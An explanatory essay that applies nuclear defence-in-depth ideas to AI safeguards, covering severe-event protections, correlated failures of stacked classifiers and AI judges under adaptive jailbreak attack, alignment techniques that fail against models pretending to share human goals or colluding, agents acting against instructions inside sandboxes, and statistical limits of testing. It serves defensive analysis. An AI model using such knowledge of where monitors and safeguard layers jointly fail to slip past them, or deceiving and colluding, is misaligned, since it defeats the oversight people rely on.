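Even a higher wall can be overtopped. The OECD NEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide for regulators, notes that the Fukushima accident raised questions about how effective defence in depth is. International standards now require designers to consider "design extension conditions," which are accidents that are more severe than the design basis or involve additional failures. The IAEA added this requirement to its main design standard in 2012 and, according to the IAEA (2016), later revised the standard to take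 account of the findings from Fukushima.

According to IAEA training material (2024), the standard requires the equipment that ultimately prevents a large radioactive release to have a safety margin even against hazards worse than those in the design basis. Where several reactors share a site, each must have its own safety systems and its own additional features for design extension conditions. The standard also calls for stronger power supplies and ways to connect equipment that is not permanently installed.

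The embankment at Hamaoka protects the plant against one cause of power loss, flooding, and only up to a certain height. A mobile generator parked on a hill can help whether the fixed generators have flooded, burned or broken down, as long as somebody can get it to the plant and connect it.

### Resilience and the four-state model

Bloomfield and Rushby define resilience broadly as a system's capacity to return to its original state after a shock, and they distinguish two types. Type 1 is resilience to events and threats within the design basis. Type 2 is resilience to anything beyond it, including known threats that the designers ignored or dismissed as incredible and threats that nobody had thought of.

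Engineers often achieve Type 1 resilience by adding spare components and making the system tolerate faults. Type 2 resilience is much harder to achieve. More varied equipment and more resources may help, but they cost money and can make the system worse at handling ordinary faults. If the laboratory bought its freezers from two manufacturers, a design flaw in one firm's freezers could not destroy every sample, but the staff would have to learn two sets of controls and would probably make more small mistakes.

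To show where recovery fits in, Bloomfield and Rushby use a model in which a system is always in one of four states:

- OK: the system is working as it should.
- Error: something inside the system is wrong, but it has not yet led to a failure.
- Safe failure: the system has failed at limited cost, like a faulty train that comes to a halt.
- Unsafe failure: the system has failed and done serious harm, like a train that crashes.

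Each strategy applies to a different transition between these states. Fault avoidance keeps the system from leaving the OK state. Fault tolerance detects an error and corrects it before the system fails. When that is impossible, failure management makes the system fail safely, so that staff can repair it and return it to service. Resilience covers recovery from an unsafe failure, which may be slow and expensive. After a train crash, for instance, the railway may have to change its signalling system.

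The freezer accident passed through three of these states. The assistant entered the error state when it misread the inventory field. A request for confirmation would have provided fault tolerance, because a technician could have corrected the mistake before any freezer changed mode. An alarm on a separate circuit could have made this a safe failure, in which staff lost a Friday evening but no samples. Instead, the samples thawed, and the laboratory could not recover because it had no duplicates.

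Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for AI because it requires a thorough understanding of how a system works inside, which nobody has for systems that learn from data. If developers cannot be sure of preventing errors, more depends on what happens after an error occurs, so step 2 is more important for AI than for reactors.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some failures, such as the leak of a secret, cannot be undone. They add that resilience does not directly apply to systems that are too important to fail, where the harm would be existential, irreversible or otherwise of high consequence to society. For such systems, they recommend using the same techniques to give early warning and detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before the system reaches a critical stage.

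The nuclear industry deals with intolerable accidents through "practical elimination," which requires designers to show that any sequence of events leading to an early or large radioactive release is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. The IAEA devotes a separate guide to this, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*. The closest equivalents in AI are probably leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data or not releasing the model at all. Both are preventive measures. The most severe harms are therefore a partial exception to step 2, because a severe-event safeguard can do very little about some of them.

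### The five levels applied to AI

AI safeguards are not labelled by level, and several could reasonably fit more than one, but each level has at least one real example.

Filtering the training data and refusal training belong at level 1, since both aim to prevent the model from producing harmful answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) arrives at a similar order of priority by adapting a hierarchy of risk reduction from safety-critical industries. It ranks AI measures by how close they are to the source of the risk, starting with the data, followed by the model, the system and the wider world.

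Monitoring belongs at level 2, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have it. But the IAEA's table pairs detection with control at that level, so a monitor that sends its alarms to an inbox nobody reads at weekends meets only the detection half of the requirement.

Level 3 deals with accidents that the designers expected. Anthropic expected people to find universal jailbreaks and prepared its rapid response procedure for that event. As with an accident procedure at a power station, someone has decided in advance what could go wrong, who will respond and how.

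At level 4 the prepared protections have failed, and staff have to limit the damage by stopping the system, revoking its access or restoring an earlier version. Ee and colleagues recall that in 2016 Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce highly offensive messages within 24 hours of its launch. Microsoft took it offline. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored the previous version. Both failures had got past the companies' preventive measures, though neither was a disaster.

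Restoring an earlier version stops further harm but does not necessarily undo the harm already done. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. A developer that has published its model's weights has almost no level 4 safeguards of its own, because it cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

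Level 5 covers measures outside the developer's premises. One existing measure is the European Union's legal requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models report serious incidents to the European Commission. Reporting is only the start of an emergency response, because the people affected also need a warning and some will need help to recover.

For biological and chemical weapons, level 5 consists mostly of non-software measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes controls on laboratory equipment and reagents among the layers of defence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest restricting access to the ingredients of weapons, developing antidotes and making likely targets harder to attack. These measures work equally well against someone who used a jailbroken model, a stolen model or a textbook. They are mostly outside an AI company's control, so its own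 test results are not evidence that they exist.

Developers began with the lower levels. Ee and colleagues compared the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 with lists of good practice and found significant gaps, including in monitoring after release and in incident response. In December 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that mitigation in the company and government frameworks they had examined meant adjusting the model itself, which they likened to a fox guarding a henhouse. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, which included separate classifiers, came five months later and were progress mainly at levels 2 and 3.

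### A sandbox, a shutdown control and a classifier that keeps a log

Some safeguards seem to belong in both categories. For each one, it helps to ask what its builders assumed had already gone wrong and whether it would still work under those conditions.

A sandbox runs all the time, but it can be a safeguard for severe events as well as for normal operation. It may only keep a well-behaved agent from changing the wrong files by accident. It can also be the barrier that remains after an agent has begun to act against its instructions, much as a reactor's containment building stands for decades in case the core melts.

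Normal operation and severe events need different sandboxes. A sandbox that reliably stops accidental changes may still have a weakness that a capable agent could find if it looked for one. A developer that tests a sandbox only with cooperative agents has tested it only as a safeguard for normal operation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. That conclusion concerns sandboxes used as safeguards for severe events.

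In a reactor, automatic shutdown is part of the ordinary protection that operators rely on for foreseeable faults, rather than a safeguard reserved for severe events. The IAEA's advisers counted the complete loss of the shutdown system among the severe failures for which the industry had added further measures. A plan that only involves switching off an AI system therefore does not reach level 4, because it provides no protection if the switch fails.

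Fukushima shows that a successful shutdown may not end the danger. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, and an AI agent can leave behind scheduled jobs, sent messages, altered records and copies of passwords. Turning off the laboratory's assistant on Saturday would have left the freezers in maintenance mode. A shutdown control protects against severe events only if it works on a misbehaving system and staff can find and reverse what the system has already done.

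The classifier in the last case blocks forbidden requests, which is prevention, and logs each one it blocks, which is a form of surveillance. After an incident, the log could help investigators find out what happened and whom to warn.

This log contains only the attempts that the classifier recognised. A severe event is more likely to come from an attempt that it missed, which the log will not include. A record of everything the system did, kept where the system cannot alter it, would be far more useful for recovery, but it would also be more expensive to store and more intrusive for users. A supplier may accurately describe its classifier as providing "incident logging" and still have nothing that helps after a missed attack.

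Step 2 therefore distinguishes between functions rather than devices. One device can perform both functions, but it needs separate evidence for each.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Ee and colleagues think nuclear power offers useful principles for AI but is not a good model to copy directly. Their first reason is that reactors are hardware and AI systems are software. Pumps wear out at rates engineers can estimate, and a spare pump will usually work when the main one wears out. Software fails because of faults in its design, and a second copy has the same faults. Adding spares therefore helps less, and the likelihood that a safeguard will fail is harder to calculate.

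AI systems also come in many more designs than reactors and fail in many more ways. Most reactors belong to a small number of well-understood types, and their worst accidents tend to follow the same course, in which the core melts and then radioactive material escapes, so the IAEA can arrange its five levels in the order an accident unfolds. A leak of personal data, a cyberattack and a thawed freezer share no such course. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Ee and colleagues add that nuclear defence in depth depends on being able to make a plant safe by shutting it down. Fukushima shows that shutting down a reactor does not always make it safe. Shutdown is even less dependable as a safeguard for an AI system that a hospital relies on, because switching it off could harm patients.

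Adversaries pose a further difficulty, which Ee and colleagues raise when they compare AI with cybersecurity. Unlike a tsunami, attackers look for the weakest point in a defence and return with better plans. They can also target the means of recovery, for example by destroying backups before they attack anything else. The *International AI Safety Report* describes defence in depth as helpful for general-purpose AI but probably not sufficient on its own, partly because such methods focus on preventing accidents.

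These objections make it unlikely that anyone could write a design basis for AI as complete as a reactor's, or calculate a trustworthy probability of failure at each level. They weaken the distinction between preventing a failure and limiting its effects much less. Cybersecurity, which Ee and colleagues prefer as a model, deals with software, varied systems and determined attackers, and its practitioners still plan separately for incidents that get past their defences. The case for measures that do not depend on a list of possible failures gets stronger as that list becomes harder to write.

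Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, develop this last point. They begin with the standard formula for total risk, which extends the earlier product of severity and frequency to a whole set of possible events:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here f is how often an event happens in a year and c is the harm it does each time. To use the formula, analysts must list every event and estimate both numbers. Gutfraind and Bier argue that this is impractical for systems built on large language models, especially when adversaries adapt, so they turn to a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields. Many of these strategies work without a full list of risks.

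Several of the strategies in the catalogue are safeguards for severe events. They include devices that quickly shut a system down, automatic containment of damage, teams ready to respond to incidents, and an old version kept running alongside a new one in case the new one fails. Gutfraind and Bier suggest that software could be "fail-safe," meaning that when something unusual happens it goes into a safe state, such as handing the task to a person.

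The formula shows why such measures can help with failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose the laboratory could lose its samples in ten ways, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of £1 million. The total risk is 10 × 0.001 × £1,000,000 = £10,000 a year. A perfect safeguard against one of the ten reduces one f to zero and cuts the total by £1,000. Keeping half the samples in another building halves every c and cuts the total by £5,000, as long as no single event reaches both buildings. The laboratory gets the full benefit even if its staff have thought of only three of the ten ways.

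On the five dimensions of scope, the second building covers many routes and actors but only one harm, the loss of samples. It protects samples from a flood, a thief or a confused assistant, but it doesn't stop the assistant from emailing patients' records to a stranger. Severe-event safeguards can be just as narrow as classifiers, and keeping duplicates could give a laboratory equally false assurance about its data protection.

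There is little evidence yet that the catalogue makes AI systems safer. Gutfraind and Bier cite one application, in which a team wanted to reduce false statements from a system that combined a language model with a store of documents. The team judged 15% of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project, and it had already considered or used another 31%. The catalogue can therefore give engineers ideas, but these figures do not measure how much the ideas reduced the risk, and the study did not consider attackers.

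Gutfraind and Bier also acknowledge that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new kinds of failure, as at Three Mile Island. For example, an attacker who learns what triggers an automatic shutdown can turn off a hospital's assistant whenever he likes. The laboratory's separate temperature alarm carries less of this risk because it can wake a technician but cannot operate the freezers.

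## Whether layers of protection fail together

The argument's third step is that other layers may not cover the gap left by a narrow safeguard, because several layers can fail together. A separate temperature alarm, for example, would have saved the samples only if whatever disabled the other protections had not also disabled the alarm.

Security engineers routinely advise developers to stack safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that this advice assumes the layers fail on different inputs. Supporters of the advice usually infer this from how different the layers look instead of measuring it.

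### The joint miss rate

Suppose two layers inspect the same harmful requests. One misses a share p₁ of them and the other misses a share p₂. The share that both miss is their joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers are independent, their joint miss rate is the product p₁p₂. Layers are independent if knowing that one missed a request does not help predict whether the other did. The rest of the formula corrects for any dependence between them.

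ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 for independent layers, 1 for layers that miss exactly the same requests, and negative for layers that tend to catch each other's misses. The square root is the product of the two layers' standard deviations, which measure how much each layer's result varies from one request to the next, and it converts the correlation into a share of requests.

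For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, the square root comes to 0.09, and the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | about 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If two safeguards' misses have a correlation of even 0.2, nearly three times as many harmful requests get through as a developer would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

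Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that the formula is exact only if both layers receive the same input. In many real stacks the layers run in sequence, and an early layer may change the text that a later one receives. They also note that the correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal, because a layer that misses more must miss something the other catches. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore be close to the maximum for one pair of layers and far below it for another.

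The miss rates and the correlation also depend on which cases the testers use. On requests for help with weapons, the laboratory's classifier and its rule gate might be almost independent, but on the defrost command both had a miss rate of 100%. Putting p₁ = p₂ = 1 into the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1, and the correlation has no effect on the result. Layers can be independent on the cases they cover and still give no protection against a failure that none of them covers.

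### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several layers fail, as when the flood at Fukushima disabled several power supplies at once. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. The laboratory's classifier and rule gate could fail together in this way if the supplier ran both on one server and the assistant kept working when that server crashed.

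Engineers often estimate this danger with the beta factor, written β. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes it as the probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too, where a channel is one of several parallel protections. In a simple version with two identical channels, each fails with probability q, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that also disables the other channel. The chance that both fail is then roughly:

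βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is 1% and β is 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%. Independent channels would both fail 0.01% of the time, so a modest shared cause makes joint failure more than ten times as likely.

The effect grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai's ten independent techniques each fail one time in ten, so all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If 1% of each technique's failures instead came from a cause that disables all ten, the chance of total failure would be at least 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher. An eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly change this figure, so the developer would do better to remove the shared cause.

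### Cases that are hard for every layer

The beta factor suits equipment that breaks down. But two classifiers can miss the same jailbreak because it is difficult to recognise, even when both are running normally on separate computers.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies a model of this effect that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software in the 1980s. In their model, each case has its own difficulty for each layer. The rate at which both layers miss a case is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. This covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

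For example, suppose that 90% of harmful requests are easy, and each of two layers misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses half of them. Each layer's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. A developer who multiplied the two overall rates would predict a joint miss rate of 0.35%. But even if the layers are independent within each group, they jointly miss 0.01% of the easy requests and 25% of the hard ones. Their joint miss rate is therefore about 2.5%, about seven times the prediction.

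Littlewood and Miller showed that layers can also fail together less often than independent layers would, if developers deliberately build them by different methods. Suppose two kinds of request are equally common, and one layer misses 20% of the first kind and none of the second, while the other layer does the reverse. Each layer misses 10% of requests overall, but no request gets past both.

Ghanem examines software that AI models write, defend and test. Under a long-established standard, a reviewer is independent if it has separate technical staff, management and funding. Ghanem objects that two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Even models from different vendors are often trained on much of the same public text.

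Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewing model misses the writing model's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from other sources. If it misses 20% of the writing model's mistakes and 10% of the others, the ratio is 2, and the two models are failing together. Ghanem hypothesizes that models that write, defend and test software would all share such blind spots, but nobody has yet measured all three roles together.

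### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Airbus used two versions to control the wing slats and flaps on its A310 airliner. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected itself. The promised gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently, so Knight and Leveson tested that assumption.

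Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

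Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Going by the paper's statistics, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Programs by students at different universities also failed together, because many students had independently made the same mistake. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

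About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, compilers and ordinary tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, testing each layer more thoroughly by itself would reduce its failures but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide with failures in other layers.

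The experiment used one fairly short program. Most of the students had little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made mistakes that others shared. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems and 23 underlying models to write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Some of the strongest overlaps were between programs written by different agents or in different languages. *A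 Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) explains that such overlaps had received little attention because research on model-written code had mostly examined whether programs worked and how much they varied, neither of which shows whether they fail together.

The two teams disagree about what caused the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson believed that none came from ambiguity in the specification. Ron and colleagues gave the agents the original specification and traced most of the errors to weaknesses in it. The cause matters because a developer can rewrite an ambiguous instruction but may be unable to make a hard problem easier.

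### Rules and AI judges

Yang measured joint failure in five gates that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One gate had 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were AI judges, chat models that read the action and decide whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. All five assessed the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

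A pair of judges and a pair made up of the rule layer and a judge gave very different results:

| | Two AI judges | Rule layer and AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates separately | 10.5% and 10.5% | 13.4% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.3 | 2.1 |

With the measured figures, the joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 for the judges and about −0.02 for the rule layer and judge. Together, the judges let through almost five times as many harmful actions as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict.

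The last row is a measure that Yang devised. It converts a measured joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the judges, g is 10.5%, so n = −2.96 ÷ −2.25, or about 1.3. The second judge added about as much protection as a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 11.9%, so n = −4.38 ÷ −2.13, or about 2.1. Chance could easily produce the excess over 2, since it depends on only seven joint misses.

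The measure needs care when the layers' separate miss rates differ widely, because n can then be well above 1 even if the worse layer also misses every case that the better one misses. The miss rates in these two pairs are similar, so this makes little difference here.

#### Different vendors and referrals to people

Using judges from different companies did not make their failures independent. Yang paired a judge from OpenAI with one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the two were equivalent to 1.26 independent layers. The four judges in the main study were together equivalent to only 1.65.

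Both of these figures count an action as missed if the judge referred it to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The choice of how to count referrals reversed five of Yang's conclusions, though the main contrast between the two kinds of pair remained. At the laboratory, a referral might count as a catch on a Tuesday morning but not on a Saturday, when nobody would be there to receive it.

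#### Improving a layer without improving the stack

A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value in the stack. Yang added cloud-computing rules to the rule layer and lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges already recognised those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

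#### Limits of the result

The rule layer did much worse on unfamiliar material. It missed 52.9% of a collection of 87 harmful actions, mostly involving cloud services and other areas that its default rules did not cover. Even if its misses were independent of those of a judge that misses 10.5% of cases, the two together would still miss about 5.6%, slightly more than Yang's two correlated judges.

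On a further collection of cases from another research team, every layer missed most of the harmful ones, and the rule layer and the judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Yang therefore says the study detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but did not establish that they are independent. The tests Yang had specified in advance for establishing independence failed.

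No one adapted their actions to get past the gates, either. The results cover a fixed set of cases, but an attacker can keep searching for the few that both layers miss, so a score of 2.1 is not evidence of protection against such an attacker.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against automated adversaries that adapted to them. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the tests on a version of Llama 2 that refuses harmful requests more readily. The safeguards included text filters, a classifier and two probes of the model's internal activity. The test set contained 100 harmful requests.

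They argue that researchers have confused three quantities:

- Shared vulnerability is how far two safeguards give way on the same harmful requests when an adversary attacks each one separately.
- Shared failure on one input is how far two safeguards miss exactly the same text, which is what the joint-miss formula describes.
- The remaining risk of the whole stack is how often an adversary gets through all the safeguards working together.

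#### Shared vulnerability and the baseline

Among pairs that did not include the classifier, the correlations for shared vulnerability ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model several times with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between two such runs was 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is too little to distinguish from chance, so these correlations do not show that the safeguards have weaknesses in common.

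Much of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily the undefended model answered each request, the average correlation among these pairs fell by 71%. On Llama 2 it fell by only 34%, so how much of the correlation difficulty explains varies between models.

The experiment could not separate weaknesses the safeguards shared from the effect of facing the same easy and hard requests, so this result does not show that the safeguards were independent. Yang had the same problem with the AI judges. Estimates of how much of their joint failure came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured it.

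#### Shared failure on one input

When the safeguards received identical text, one of the filters and one of the probes had a perfect correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 inputs. A high correlation can therefore mean that two layers have the same blind spot, or merely that neither is doing anything, and a developer needs to see the results without safeguards to know which.

#### The remaining risk of the whole stack

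With all seven safeguards, the adversary got answers to about 2% of the requests on Vicuna. The classifier alone had held it to 3%, so the other six could add little. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested those six without the classifier. The adversary succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with the 47% one would expect from the six safeguards' separate results. The combination still did better than the best of the six alone, which let the adversary succeed on 65%. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

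The safeguards also interacted. Their separate results suggested that together they would refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

The classifier looked much weaker against a second adversary, which used a different method and tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. Its miss rate rose from 0.03 to 0.19, even though the other six safeguards and the undefended model all failed far less often than they had against the first adversary. If the classifier were paired with an independent safeguard whose miss rate stayed fixed, this change alone would make their joint miss rate about six times higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measure of how well layers complement each other applies only to a particular stack, adversary and model.

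They also cite earlier research in which attackers defeated a layered pipeline stage by stage.

Both models are old and small, and the study covers only single-message attempts, so its percentages are a poor guide to the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The method also becomes less informative as safeguards improve, because a classifier that almost never fails leaves researchers with too few failures to tell whether they coincide with those of other safeguards.

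### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Gates and classifiers act on a model's inputs or outputs. Dung and Mai ask whether techniques for shaping the model itself also share weaknesses. They compare seven alignment techniques, methods of getting a model to behave as people intend, with seven conditions in which they might fail.

The conditions are:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost.
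- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training changes dangerously in new situations.

Their table can be summarised by counting the conditions that they mark as a problem for each technique:

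| Technique | How it works | Conditions marked as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
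| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five problems, mainly because all three rely on the same standard training process, according to Dung and Mai. They are also among the cheapest techniques to use. Adding AI feedback to human feedback might make a model behave better in everyday use but would give little extra protection if the model were pretending to share its developers' goals.

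Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical. They reasoned from published research, ran no experiments, and call their findings highly exploratory and uncertain. A shared condition also doesn't establish that failures are correlated, because two techniques might both be at risk from deceptive models yet fail against different ones. These counts can't be used in the joint-miss formula, but they do suggest which combinations to test first.

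The paper is also inconsistent about representation engineering. Its table and detailed analysis treat dangerous behaviour in new situations as a key problem for this technique, because altering a model's internal patterns might teach it to deceive more effectively. But its later discussion lists early deception as the technique's only problem among the seven. This inconsistency affects one of the paper's main recommendations, to combine representation engineering with debate because together they would prevent almost all of the failures. If the table is right, both techniques are vulnerable to dangerous behaviour in new situations, so combining them would not solve that problem.

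### What a correlated layer is still worth

Correlation between layers' failures makes an extra layer less valuable, but not necessarily worthless. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second layer lowers the joint miss rate whenever it catches anything the first one misses. The rate falls by p₁, the first layer's miss rate, multiplied by the share of those misses that the second layer catches.

In Yang's data, one judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. A second judge caught 30 of those 59, while the rule layer caught 52. The second judge would be well worth adding if nothing better were available, but a developer who could add only one layer should choose the rules for actions like these.

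Redundancy also reduced failures in Ron and colleagues' study, even though the programs shared mistakes. A single program failed an average of 387 times in the million cases. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average fell to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed.

A developer choosing a second layer should therefore consider how often it misses the same cases as the first, as well as its own miss rate. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of harmful cases. Adding a second layer that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two layers' misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 5.5%. Adding an independent layer that misses 30% lowers it to 3%. In research, Dung and Mai would likewise often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one that fails alongside existing techniques.

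A developer has to weigh these benefits against the extra cost and the harmless requests that another layer will block. The benefits also depend on the extra layer catching something the others miss, which Yang's cloud rules did not do. Results from testing each layer separately can mislead, so a developer has to test the layers together.

The laboratory's separate temperature alarm would add a new kind of protection, because it responds to heat and would sound even if the defrost command looked routine. It would still need its own battery, because otherwise a single power cut could both warm the freezers and silence the alarm.

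## What tests can show about failures that have not been seen

The argument's fourth step is that tests may not reveal a gap. A failure may be too rare to appear in the number of trials testers can run, or nobody may have tried the conditions that cause it. Testers can use statistics to estimate the chance of missing a rare failure, but not the chance of missing one that occurs only under untried conditions.

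### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of requests, and each request is an independent trial. It handles one request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n requests and no failures want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies:

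(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system doesn't fail in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n trials fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

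Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on the harm each failure causes and how often people use the system. If the laboratory's assistant handles 50 requests a day, it will fail once every 20 working days on average. The laboratory can tolerate a duplicate order for gloves that often, but not a thawed freezer.

### One failure in a billion hours

The rule of three also works for a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of requests. In civil aviation, the usual requirement for a catastrophic failure is a rate below one in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a calculation that this requirement still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Using tests to support a claim that a system meets the requirement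 would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another method. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

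After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, a system must therefore already have run for a billion hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. This is a third of the time required by the rule of three, because even odds are a weaker standard than 95% confidence.

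Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 22 times the average time between failures it had reached at that point. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the average it had reached by then. Each improvement took proportionally more testing because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

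A repair can also introduce a new fault, so hours run without failure before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program. This matters for AI because developers revise their models every few months.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has relaxed the old limit. But they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation matches the real environment and whether the checking program correctly marks each run as a pass or a failure. They also explain that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Their earlier paper is often misread as setting a fixed limit.

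### Evidence from outside the tests

Aircraft do meet the billion-hour requirement, as far as their safety record can show. Regulators can approve them without waiting 115,000 years because they have evidence besides the test results. The even odds above apply to an observer who has only the test results.

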